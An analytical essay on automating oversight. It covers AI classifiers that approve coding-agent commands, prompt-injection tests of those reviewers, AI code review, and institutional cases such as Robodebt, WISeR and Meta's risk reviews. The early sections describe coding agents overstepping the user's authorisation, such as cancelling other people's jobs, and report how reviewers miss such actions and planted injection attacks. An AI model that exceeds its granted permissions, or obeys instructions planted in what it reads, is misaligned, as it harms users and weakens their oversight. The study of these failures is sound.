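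Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about how much the reviewer should see. Anthropic hides the agent's messages from its reviewer, a classifier, so that they can't lead it to a bad decision. It also hides the results of earlier actions, since an attacker may have planted instructions in a web page or file. When Anthropic tried including both, the classifier did worse on overeager actions. With both hidden, however, the classifier can't always tell whether the agent looked up the name of a job it is trying to cancel or made it up. OpenAI's reviewer sees more context and can look things up for itself, though it rarely does.

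Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them, which left 720 for review. Auto-review approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Under the old arrangement, the user would have received 720 requests instead of three. OpenAI warns that the proportions vary with the work and the settings. In this example, the sandbox accounts for most of the automation, and its limits don't depend on any model's judgment.

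### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic's main evidence that auto mode is safer than human approval is a study from August 2026. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers to work with the coding agent in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it did no damage.

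The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6 percent), while the classifier stopped 937 (89 percent). The testers' rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, but the classifier's stayed the same. Fatigue explains only part of the problem, since testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session.

Anthropic's figures suggest that combining the two, as screening programmes do with two radiologists, would have added very little. The classifier stopped 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers stopped only six that the classifier allowed. If a tester had checked every command after the classifier, the catch rate would have risen from 89 percent to 89.6 percent. The testers caught about 15 percent of the commands that the classifier caught, but only 5 percent of those it missed.

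However, the testers were not working on their own code and had nothing of their own at risk. People may be more careful with their company's customer records than the testers were with a stranger's practice files. The study also compared the classifier with people who click through prompts in the usual way, so it can't show how the classifier compares with an engineer who reads and considers each command carefully. Anthropic also doesn't report how many safe commands the testers and the classifier refused in these sessions, which matters because a reviewer that refused everything would have caught all 1,053.

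From May to June 2026, Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from users who had agreed to such analysis. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. These users had real projects to lose, which answers one objection to the study. But they chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say what share of sessions was flagged in each mode. If its systems had flagged 1 percent of manual sessions and 3 percent of auto mode sessions, serious harm would have been slightly more common under auto mode overall.

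### What the classifiers miss

Planted commands that are "clearly dangerous" may be easier to catch than the mistakes agents actually make. By the launch in March, Anthropic had tested the classifier on 52 real overeager actions from its own employees' sessions, and it let through 17 percent, or about nine. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 30 percent. It might be higher for dangers that are hard to notice, because the collection included only actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards.

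In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated a vague request, or an earlier approval of something similar, as permission for the action. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

OpenAI tested Auto-review on invented cases of overeager behaviour, and it correctly denied 90.3 percent. This doesn't show that OpenAI's reviewer is better than Anthropic's, because invented cases may be easier to catch. Anthropic's classifier missed 5.7 percent of 1,000 invented attempts to send data outside the company, a much smaller share than it missed among the real cases, although the invented attempts also involved a different type of behaviour.

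Anthropic could have missed fewer cases by accepting more false alarms. The classifier's fast first stage errs on the side of blocking, and alone it would miss 6.6 percent of the 52 real cases but block 8.5 percent of harmless actions. The slower second stage rechecks whatever the first one flagged, which cuts false alarms to 0.4 percent but raises misses to 17 percent. In terms of the act-or-ask formula, Anthropic accepted a lower catch rate to get fewer needless refusals, and it made that choice for users with very different amounts to lose.

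Refusals go to the agent first because even a false alarm rate of 0.4 percent can make most refusals wrong when dangerous actions are rare. Suppose one in 1,000 actions is dangerous. Among 100,000 actions, the classifier would stop 83 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 400 harmless ones, so only about one refusal in six would be right. A user who had to judge them all would soon start approving the actions without checking. After a false alarm, the agent usually needs only one more attempt. But a user who is away from the screen may not notice that her agent tried something dangerous.

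### Tests by outsiders

Anthropic paid two outside companies to test auto mode. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, and Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent. Anthropic says this figure doesn't apply to ordinary use, because the attacks were designed to find weaknesses.

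Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83 percent of attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the comparison.

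The zero successes against auto mode are weak evidence about its classifier, since only 0.09 percent of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no approval check at all. Auto-review had more attacks to stop, because 19.03 percent succeeded against OpenAI's model without it. Auto mode's result is also less certain than it might seem from 720 attempts. If each scenario counts as one test, zero successes in 72 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4 percent on new scenarios. Crosley (2026), in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, reports that an outside researcher got attacks through in most of a very small number of runs in late August. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) welcomed Anthropic's results but wanted more independent confirmation.

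In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) note that if the agent ignores an attack in such a test, it never proposes the harmful action, so nobody learns whether the reviewer would have allowed it. They therefore asked the reviewer to judge actions the task did not require, whether or not an agent had proposed them. For example, if the task is to raise a rent payment, the reviewer should not allow a transfer to an unknown account. They tested five systems, including auto mode, and found that a system's record against attacks did not predict how much unnecessary access it left open.

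The first independent evaluation of auto mode was less favourable than Anthropic's. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, wrote 128 requests that were clear about the goal but often vague about its limits, such as a request to cancel old jobs on a system where other people's jobs had similar names. The agent attempted 142 actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, and auto mode allowed 115 (81 percent). Fixed rules allowed 51 of the 142 without sending them to the classifier, which reviewed the other 91 and allowed 64. The classifier also blocked almost a third of the safe actions it reviewed.

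Ji and colleagues stress that their 81 percent miss rate isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17 percent, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. They also didn't test human reviewers, and a person clicking through the same prompts might have done no better. But their results show how much a miss rate depends on the cases tested. A company whose staff often give vague instructions on shared systems should expect more misses than Anthropic reports.

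Clearer instructions may prevent some of these actions before any reviewer sees them. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) tested Claude Code on pairs of harmless tasks that differed only in whether the prompt stated what the user consented to. The agent overstepped in 17.1 percent of the tasks without that statement and in none of the tasks with it.

Even if every instruction were clear, a reviewer that reads only the command couldn't always tell what it would do. The same command can delete temporary files in one project and source code in another, because its effect depends on other files that it uses. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces Caper, a system that first runs each command in an isolated environment. A model then reviews a short report of what the command did, and the system keeps the result or restores the earlier state.

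Wu and colleagues compared Caper with auto mode inside Claude Code, using the same models in both. On 682 tasks, 14.8 percent ended in harm with auto mode and 10.0 percent with Caper. On another set of tasks, in which every dangerous command looked harmless, 62.7 percent ended in harm with auto mode and 6.9 percent with Caper. In a separate test without Claude Code, the reviewing model blocked 61.8 percent of truly harmless commands when given only the conversation, and 1.0 percent when also given the report. Making the model more suspicious would not have reduced these mistaken blocks, because it was already blocking too much.

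These results also need some caution because Wu and colleagues designed both Caper and one of the two sets of tasks, and they ran auto mode with models from other companies in place of Anthropic's. Caper also can't take back a message once it has left the computer, so it has to cut off the network while it tries out a command. But its principle is similar to that of the holding folder for deleted files. An organisation can let a system do more alone if someone or something checks the result while it can still be undone.

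### From preview to default

Auto mode began in March 2026 as a research preview for customers on one business plan. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* presented it as a middle path for people who wanted to start a long task and walk away. On August 14, it became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans. On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps the following week. By November 12, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive Claude Code sessions started in auto mode on every plan. Manual approval remained the default for unattended runs and in a configuration for customers covered by American health privacy law.

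The switch adds a check for users who had turned approval off and for those with very broad permission rules, which auto mode sets aside. Users who read every command carefully lose a check unless they change the setting back. In its March post, Anthropic wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for this last group.

Neither company claims that its reviewer guarantees safety. OpenAI says its testers found ways to mislead Auto-review, and that Auto-review isn't designed to protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. At one point OpenAI withheld automatic approval from its most powerful version of GPT-5.6 as a precaution, according to Zac Hall of the news site 9to5Mac. Anthropic still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the systems that customers depend on).

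That advice seems at odds with a study in which people caught 13.6 percent of dangerous commands, unless an engineer who checks two important changes a day does much better than a tester facing her sixtieth prompt. Users reject 39 percent of plans, which suggests that people pay more attention to larger and rarer decisions. But Anthropic has not published a catch rate for careful reviewers, so a company that follows the advice would have to plant errors and measure how many its own engineers catch.

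### Who reviews the finished code?

Auto mode lets an agent edit project files without review because people can inspect the edits later, usually in a pull request. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code that colleagues can review before it takes effect. Anthropic reports that team and enterprise customers who adopted auto mode produce about 25 percent more pull requests. Automating command approval therefore creates more work in reviewing pull requests, which companies are also automating.

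OpenAI has every internal pull request reviewed by a version of Codex, and by October 2025 the same system was handling more than 100,000 a day from outside the company. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that they accepted a lower catch rate in exchange for fewer false alarms, because engineers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. The reviewer should comment only when this value is positive:

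*P*(correct) × saving − cost of checking − *P*(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose checking a comment costs 10 euros of an engineer's time, and a false alarm does another 40 euros of damage through delay and lost trust. A comment about a bug that would cost 200 euros is then worth making if it is at least 21 percent likely to be correct, but the threshold rises to 91 percent for a flaw that would cost 15 euros.

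Authors changed their code in response to 52.7 percent of the reviewer's comments. This suggests that many comments are useful, but it doesn't measure how many bugs the reviewer missed. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk, since a team may take a review without comments as proof that the code is safe.

The reviewer also shares its underlying model with the agent that writes much of the code, so the two may overlook the same mistakes. OpenAI watches for this by comparing how often authors make a change after a comment. They did so after 46 percent of comments on pull requests written entirely by Codex and 53 percent of comments on those written by people. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on both, but the comparison can't detect errors that the writer and the reviewer both missed, because those produce no comments.

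In this role the reviewer still only assists, if a person decides whether to accept the change. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company where it became less common for a person to decide. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21 to 44, and by the end AI had written about 90 percent of them.

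The number of code reviewers grew to 1.5 times its earlier level while the number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

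For every 100 pull requests early in 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. With that growth, the number with written human comments rose from 39 to about 65, so reviewers did not do less work. But the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. Late in the study, the company also began to approve some pull requests automatically.

Nothing obvious went wrong. The share of pull requests that merely undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers didn't have to fix their AI-written code unusually often in the following two weeks. Perhaps much of the earlier human review had caught little, or perhaps the damage takes longer to appear. He et al. can't distinguish these explanations because they didn't measure security holes, outages or whether code gradually became harder to maintain. They conclude only that quality did not suddenly drop. The company was unusually well suited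 to the change, with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects. It also could not randomly assign developers to use AI.

Results from open-source projects are more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed AI-related projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and this rate hardly changed over time. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a small number of prolific accounts probably caused it. Among the heaviest users of automation, called "fleet operators" in the analysis, the review rate fell from about 50 percent before these agents were in use to below 30 percent. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) cites other studies in which many agent-written pull requests had no human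 review, although those that were reviewed went through more rounds of review than human-written code.

The chance to inspect changes later is a weaker reason to let an agent edit files unchecked at a company like the one He and colleagues studied, where nobody inspects about a third of pull requests. He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes may go through without human review, and track which code no person has read. A company could then reserve its reviewers' time for payments, passwords and customer data, where a bug that two models missed would do the most harm.

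## What happened when institutions automated part of their case reviews?

When the model that reviews a coding agent's commands makes a mistake, much of the harm falls on the user or company that chose to rely on it. Governments, insurers and technology companies have also automated reviews whose mistakes harm people who had no say in the decision to automate.

### Robodebt

The clearest case comes from Australia and involved no AI. The government had long used computers to compare the income welfare recipients reported with their tax records, and an officer investigated any discrepancy before the government claimed a debt. From 2015, under a scheme that became known as Robodebt, a computer calculated the debt and sent the notice, and recipients had to prove they didn't owe the money.

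LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, reports that the scheme started with a limited release and was sending more than 20,000 notices a week in the weeks before Christmas 2016. The Australian Government later counted 681,292 reviews under one part of the scheme from early 2017.

The computer calculated the debts by averaging income. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax records showed income over longer periods, so the computer spread it evenly across the fortnights. Suppose a student earns 15,600 dollars in six months of work, claims no benefits during that time, and is then unemployed for six months. If the benefit is 600 dollars a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned, she correctly receives 600 dollars in each of the 13 fortnights without work, or 7,800 dollars in all. Averaging makes it look as if she earned 600 dollars in every fortnight of the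 year, which would have halved her benefit, so the computer bills her for 3,900 dollars she does not owe.

A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported on the scheme in July 2023. In the report's preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the Commission called averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology". It also found that the scheme broke the income calculation rules in the Social Security Act, according to APRA (2024), a financial regulator that summarised the report for its own purposes. According to Mortgage Business, the government raised 1.73 billion Australian dollars in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, or roughly 4,000 dollars each. The Commission described families who received a debt notice at Christmas and young people driven to despair. The government eventually cancelled the debts and repaid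 about 750 million dollars it had already collected.

Robodebt, often cited as proof that a person should check each case, had two separate faults. The first was the averaging rule. If the government had kept its officers and told them to accept averaged income as proof, they would have claimed the same 3,900 dollars from the student, however carefully they worked. The second was that nobody had to find out whether she had worked all year. Even with a lawful formula, some tax records would have been wrong or incomplete, and people who had moved house or lost their payslips would have had trouble correcting them.

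The two faults were connected, because averaging allowed the government to do without the officers. A lawful calculation needed evidence of what people earned each fortnight, and collecting that evidence was the slow part of the old review. The government could have automated the comparison of records and kept officers to make the enquiries, but this would have saved much less work.

It could also have tested the formula with little effort by running it on the many closed cases in which officers had seen the payslips. This would have shown how often averaging produced a debt where the officers had found none.

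### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

In Robodebt the computer plainly decided, but whether a computer decided is the main dispute in a lawsuit against UnitedHealth, an American insurer. UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, which are private alternatives to the public health insurance for older people. Its subsidiary naviHealth developed nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care, for example in a rehabilitation facility. The plaintiffs, who are former patients or their heirs, allege that the companies used the tool to deny care that the plans covered, according to the case summary in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026).

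UnitedHealth says nH Predict only assists. A spokesperson for Optum, another of its subsidiaries, told the trade publication Becker's that the tool is a guide to the care a patient may need, and that coverage decisions depend on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan.

That could be formally true and still leave staff with little to decide. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* cites an investigation in which the health news site STAT reported that managers set staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the length the algorithm projected. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1 percent is less than five hours. An employee who had to meet that target for every patient could not give someone two more days, even if a doctor recommended them. If the target applied only to the average across patients, the employee could extend one stay only by shortening another.

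The court has not yet ruled on whether the allegations are true. On March 9, 2026, a judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over internal records that should help answer that question. They include records on whether the company designed the tool to override doctors' clinical judgment (Albarazi, 2026, *UnitedHealth Must Reveal Nitty-Gritty In Claim Denial AI Case*). In August, the two sides were still arguing over which defences UnitedHealth may raise (*Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026), and the court had not yet decided whether the case could proceed as a class action.

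Figures on overturned appeals would not show the error rate among all refusals either. If 100 of 10,000 refused patients appeal and 80 win, the insurer was wrong in 80 percent of the appealed cases. But patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the error rate among the other 9,900 refusals is probably lower, though it could still be far above zero because people who have just left hospital may be too ill to appeal. To find the overall rate, someone would have to review a random sample of all refusals.

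### Medicare's WISeR model

Traditional Medicare, in which the government pays for care directly, has rarely required doctors to get approval before treatment, known as prior authorisation. This changed in six states on January 1, 2026, when the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model began. For services such as steroid injections into the spine and skin substitutes for chronic wounds, doctors there must request prior authorisation or face a review before Medicare pays. Six private companies handle the reviews with the help of AI.

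CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, requires an appropriately licensed clinician to review every refusal. It has no such requirement for approvals, so software could approve a request alone.

The way CMS pays the companies, however, gives them an incentive to refuse requests. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that they receive a share of the savings when a request doesn't lead to a paid claim. The contractors that normally process Medicare claims receive only the cost of their reviews. CMS tries to offset this incentive by paying companies less if they score badly on quality. According to the National Law Review, a company also earns nothing from a refusal if the doctor resubmits the request and gets approval within 120 days, and it must return the payment if the doctor wins an appeal.

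These penalties apply only if the doctor challenges the refusal. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) explains that a doctor can appeal only after performing the service and submitting a claim, which means treating the patient without knowing whether Medicare will pay. If doctors successfully challenge one in five wrong refusals, the company keeps its payment for the other four. A low number of overturned refusals would therefore be weak evidence that the companies are refusing the right requests.

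CMS's letters from the first three months, released after a lawsuit by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, show more basic problems. Hanson reports that the New Jersey contractor had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, although it was supposed to make an initial decision within three days. The Arizona contractor had sent no decision letters when CMS wrote to it. CMS also questioned "denial patterns" at the Washington contractor. The New Jersey company took responsibility and said it had fixed most causes of the backlog, while the Arizona company said its problems were technical and had not affected clinical review.

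Writing for EFF in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, Cohen (2026) says an earlier release of about 1,000 pages shows widespread delays and denials and includes reports of patient harm. EFF campaigns against the programme, and the reports don't show how common harm was. Hanson notes that the letters released later don't establish that any patient lost necessary care. But in an April survey of 16 hospitals in Washington State, approval alone took four to eight weeks for procedures that patients used to have within about two weeks.

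The best measure of the programme's effect so far is a study by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, which compared the six states with the rest of the country. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that in the first six months, steroid injections into the spine fell by 15.0 percent from their earlier level, and the other services by 19.5 percent. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports that the volume of services that didn't need authorisation did not change significantly. This makes it more likely that WISeR caused the drop.

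Neprash said the study can't yet show whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. The study also doesn't give the share of requests that the companies refused. Some doctors may have stopped offering a service to avoid the paperwork, in which case there was no request to refuse.

As of November 2026, WISeR was still running. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a resolution to repeal it. A House committee had approved a ban on funding the programme, but that bill stalled, and Congress instead passed a temporary spending law that runs out on December 11.

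### Meta's risk reviews

Before Meta releases a new feature on Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp, it reviews whether the feature could violate users' privacy, harm children or spread dangerous content. People used to do nearly all of this work. Internal documents obtained by the American broadcaster NPR described a plan to automate up to 90 percent of these reviews (Allyn and Bond, 2025, *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*).

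Under the plan, a product team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases gets an "instant decision" that lists the risks and the requirements for addressing them. The team confirms that it has met those requirements, then launches. Under the old system, it could not launch until a risk assessor agreed. People would still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but no longer by default.

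Meta told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions, kept human experts for "novel and complex issues", and audited the automated decisions, but the documents showed that Meta was also considering automating reviews of AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, later disputed NPR's account. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes him as saying that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta". He said that people write rules in advance, such as when a product must delete data, software applies them, and anything the rules don't cover goes to a person.

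If a team can launch after an instant decision and its own confirmation, the automated system is acting rather than assisting, even if Sherman is right that people write all the rules. The person who still takes part belongs to the team whose work is under review. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, and that Meta judges its product teams partly on how fast they launch. He said earlier self-assessments had sometimes become box-checking exercises that missed significant risks.

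Not all the critics opposed automation. Krieger saw room for some, and Katie Harbath, a former public policy director at Facebook, said a company needs more AI to combine speed with quality, though she wanted people to check the systems. But *Does Meta Care About User Safety?* (Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji, 2025), written for the privacy group EPIC, argues that AI isn't suited to this work at all.

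In October 2025, Meta reportedly cut more than 100 jobs in its privacy and risk teams. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* quotes an internal memo in which Michel Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for products, attributed the cuts to a move from manual reviews to "a more consistent and automated process". The cuts make it harder to return to manual reviews, because Meta would first have to hire and train new reviewers.

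In *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, Protti (2026) says that AI now does a first pass in most cases, while experts check for accuracy and focus on new and serious problems. The aim is to make manual processes "the fallback". He says the programme finds risks earlier and applies safeguards more consistently, but gives no figures for the risks it misses.

Meta's audits could supply such figures if they are large enough. Protti says the company carries out tens of thousands of reviews a year. If software decides 90 percent of 30,000 reviews, it makes 27,000 decisions a year. If auditors examine 500 of those at random and find no serious mistakes, the true rate of serious mistakes could still be as high as 0.6 percent, or about 160 launches a year. Meta would do better to audit more heavily where a mistake would be worst, such as in features for children.

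### A conference that stopped at assistance

AAAI-26, a large conference on artificial intelligence, also had more to review than its staff could easily handle. It received over 30,000 papers, about twice as many as the year before. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the conference used AI to write one clearly labelled review of each of the 22,977 papers that entered full review. This took less than a day and cost less than a dollar per paper. The AI reviews didn't give scores or recommend accepting or rejecting papers, and they didn't replace any human reviewer.

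Biswas and colleagues then asked authors, reviewers and senior committee members to rate the reviews, and received 5,834 responses.

| Statement about the AI reviews | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| They were useful | 53.9% | 20.2% |
| They will be useful in future peer review | 61.5% | 14.5% |
| They found problems that a human reviewer would have had difficulty catching* | 46.6% | 21.3% |
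| They missed points that a human reviewer would probably have caught* | 49.4% | 14.0% |
| They changed the respondent's view of the paper* | 13.8% | 55.6% |

*Reviewers and committee members only.

Respondents rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest gap was in finding technical errors, where the AI reviews scored 0.67 points higher on a scale from −2 to 2. Respondents also thought the AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors of their own. In written comments, respondents most often complained that the AI reviews were poor at assessing a paper's novelty and importance.

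People with strong opinions may have been more likely to respond, and the survey measured what people thought of the reviews, not whether the conference accepted better papers. A separate test came closer to measuring how many errors the system catches. Biswas and colleagues had a language model insert 783 errors into published papers, and their system found 64 percent of them, compared with 43 percent for a model given a single instruction to review the paper. The test doesn't show how often the system criticised something that was correct. The researchers also built the system they tested, and OpenAI, a sponsor of the conference, donated the computing credits.

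Because the AI only assisted, the organisers needed as many human reviews as before. Reviewers and committee members also had an extra document to read, and some complained about its length. But a bad AI review could get a paper rejected only if it convinced a person, and it gave no score that could anchor that person's judgement. The pilot can't show whether AI could decide some papers alone, because the AI never gave a verdict. To find out, the organisers could start with shadow running, in which the AI's verdicts are recorded but not used.

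### A machine that may grant but not refuse

WISeR's rule on refusals is one-directional automation, in which software may grant a request alone but only a person may refuse it. Some American states have similar laws for health insurers. The arrangement is attractive because it saves time on easy approvals, and people who get what they asked for rarely mind that software decided. People who are refused have someone who can explain the decision and reconsider it, which also satisfies those who believe in a right to a human decision.

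A wrong approval can also do harm. Unnecessary surgery puts a patient at risk for no benefit, and someone who receives a welfare payment by mistake may have to repay it years later. Wrong approvals can also cost taxpayers a lot. Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care* cites the health policy organisation KFF, which found that Medicare spent 10.3 billion dollars on skin substitutes in 2024, and that the average cost per service had risen from about 2,300 dollars in 2019 to 21,200. If software approved these requests too easily, hardly anyone would complain, since the doctor gets paid and the patient gets treated.

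The clinician who handles refusals may also defer to the software. Suppose doctors send in 1,000 requests, of which 900 meet the coverage rules. The software approves 860, including 20 that it should have refused, and sends the other 140 to clinicians. Sixty of those meet the rules. If the clinicians approve only half of the 60, they turn down 30 patients who should have been covered. They also know that the software didn't approve anything in their queue, so they may expect to refuse a request before they open the file. EFF and other critics of WISeR have raised this concern about deference, but nobody has published how often its clinicians catch wrong refusals.

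One remedy is to add 140 randomly chosen approved requests to the queue without telling the clinicians which ones they are. The clinicians would then read 280 files instead of 140, still far fewer than 1,000. Most of the files would deserve approval, so being in the queue would no longer suggest a refusal. The added files would also include about three of the 20 wrong approvals, which nobody would otherwise check.

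A rule about refusals also doesn't help people who get no answer. The requirement for a clinician did not protect the 459 people waiting for a letter in New Jersey, because none of them had received a refusal. Treating requests as approved after a deadline would help, but it would also approve requests that should have been refused whenever the company fell behind.

In a risk review, wrongly approving a feature is more dangerous than wrongly holding one back, because the harm falls on users who don't know that a review took place. If Meta's software holds back a feature by mistake, the product team will notice and complain.

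| Decision | Harm from a wrong yes | Harm from a wrong no |
|---|---|---|
| Paying a benefit | The public overpays, and the recipient may have to repay | The recipient goes without money |
| Covering a treatment | The patient has a needless procedure, and the insurer pays for it | The patient goes without care |
| Launching a feature | Users lose privacy or safety | The company launches late |
| Clearing a mammogram | A cancer goes untreated for longer | A healthy woman has needless tests |

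For launches and mammograms, the cautious rule would be to let the machine hold a case back but allow only a person to clear it. This would save almost no work. If 95 percent of new features are harmless, people would still have to approve all of them, just as radiologists would still have to read all the normal scans. Automation saves the most time when the machine can make the most common decision, which in these reviews is to clear the case, but that is also the decision where mistakes are dangerous.

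A company in Meta's position could let software approve only changes that are easy to reverse, such as a new page layout, which the company can withdraw within minutes if users have trouble with it. Before launch, a person outside the product team should approve any change that shares personal data with advertisers, because the company can't take that data back.

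## Are there decisions a person should make even if the machine is more accurate?

A better machine would have avoided many of the failures described so far. Robodebt used a formula that could not work, and Claude Code's auto mode treated vague requests as permission. An organisation can correct a formula, test a classifier on harder cases or give the software access to files it lacked. If errors and missing context were the only objections, there would be no reason to have a person decide once the machine made fewer mistakes.

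Suppose that software decides applications for housing benefit. It has the whole file, it is wrong in 2 percent of cases, compared with 5 percent when officials decided, and its errors don't fall more heavily on any group. Someone might still object that an applicant deserves to be heard by a person, that nobody is accountable for the software's errors, or that the government has become too powerful. These objections need a justification other than accuracy, because returning the decisions to officials would mean three more wrong decisions in every 100.

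### A hearing and an explanation

*A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) retells the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only because one conscientious person looked into the result. A more accurate check would have spared her, but her case also suggests that a hearing is useful because an applicant may know something that the file lacks, or may want to argue that the usual rule should not apply to her.

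She may also want an explanation from someone who can change their mind, no matter how accurate the machine is. An official who has to explain a refusal to the applicant may find he can't defend it. Even if he still refuses, he has treated her as someone whose account of her own life counts. Some legal theorists go further and argue that the law can demand a citizen's obedience only if she can take part, as an equal, in decisions about her.

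According to *The right to human decision*, the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union and the United States have all endorsed some version of the idea that a person should be able to review important automated decisions and have the final say.

Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, doubts that a right to a human decision is justified. People already shape every automated decision when they choose the software's goal and its data, so the right can only mean that a person must exercise judgment after the machine has classified someone. He doesn't think that judgment reliably shows respect. A welfare applicant may have to expose her failings to a powerful stranger who ranks her in a few minutes and perhaps dislikes her. Huq mentions users of Woebot, an automated therapist, who found it easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged.

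He also denies that the state owes everyone reasons for its decisions. The US Supreme Court turns away most cases without explanation, and trial judges rule on objections in a word. Where reasons do matter, he argues, the software's designers already supplied them when they decided what it should predict and from which facts.

Huq mainly argues that hearings can create more errors than they correct. Suppose the software refuses a benefit to 1,000 families, 20 of whom should have received it. Twelve of those 20 appeal, as do 200 of the families it was right to refuse. If an official grants ten of the 12 good appeals and 20 of the 200 bad ones, the hearings correct ten errors and create 20, so the number of wrong decisions rises from 20 to 30. Huq adds that wealth and education may be better predictors of who appeals than the merits of the case.

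This example also shows a weakness in counting errors. After the appeals, ten eligible families are without help instead of 20, and the other 20 errors are payments to families who don't qualify. Huq is right that this money could have gone to someone in need. But an agency that considers it much worse to leave a family without a home than to pay one that doesn't qualify could reasonably prefer the 30 errors after appeals to the 20 before them.

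Huq tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" in place of a right to a human decision. Besides matching its confidence to its accuracy, the system must not rely on flawed training data and must meet the industry's usual performance standards. Lawmakers would still have to work out what due process, privacy and equality require of it. Taylor would have a complaint if the background check was a bad system, but not merely because it was wrong about her. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* describes the proposal more broadly, as a right to better decisions from people or machines, and suggests that the public's preference for human decisions may fade.

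Huq's argument works best where the law lists the facts that count. If a benefit depends only on income and household size, a sympathetic official has nothing to add once those figures are right. The argument is weaker where the law uses a word like "reasonable". The designers' reasons may explain why the software counts unpaid rent against an applicant, but they aren't an answer to her claim that she withheld it because the landlord wouldn't repair the heating. Huq also concedes that he may not have a complete answer to the view that the law's authority depends on people taking part.

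A person's signature does not guarantee a meaningful hearing. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada to cut the time needed to rule on a disputed unemployment claim from three hours to five minutes. Software would read the hearing transcript and the evidence and recommend a ruling, which a human referee would sign or revise. If the referee revised the ruling, the department would investigate the discrepancy. The claimant would still get a hearing, written reasons and a signature, but a referee who had spent five minutes on the case might be unable to defend the ruling except by repeating the software's draft. The prospect of an investigation would also give her a reason to agree with the draft.

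### Who answers for the mistakes?

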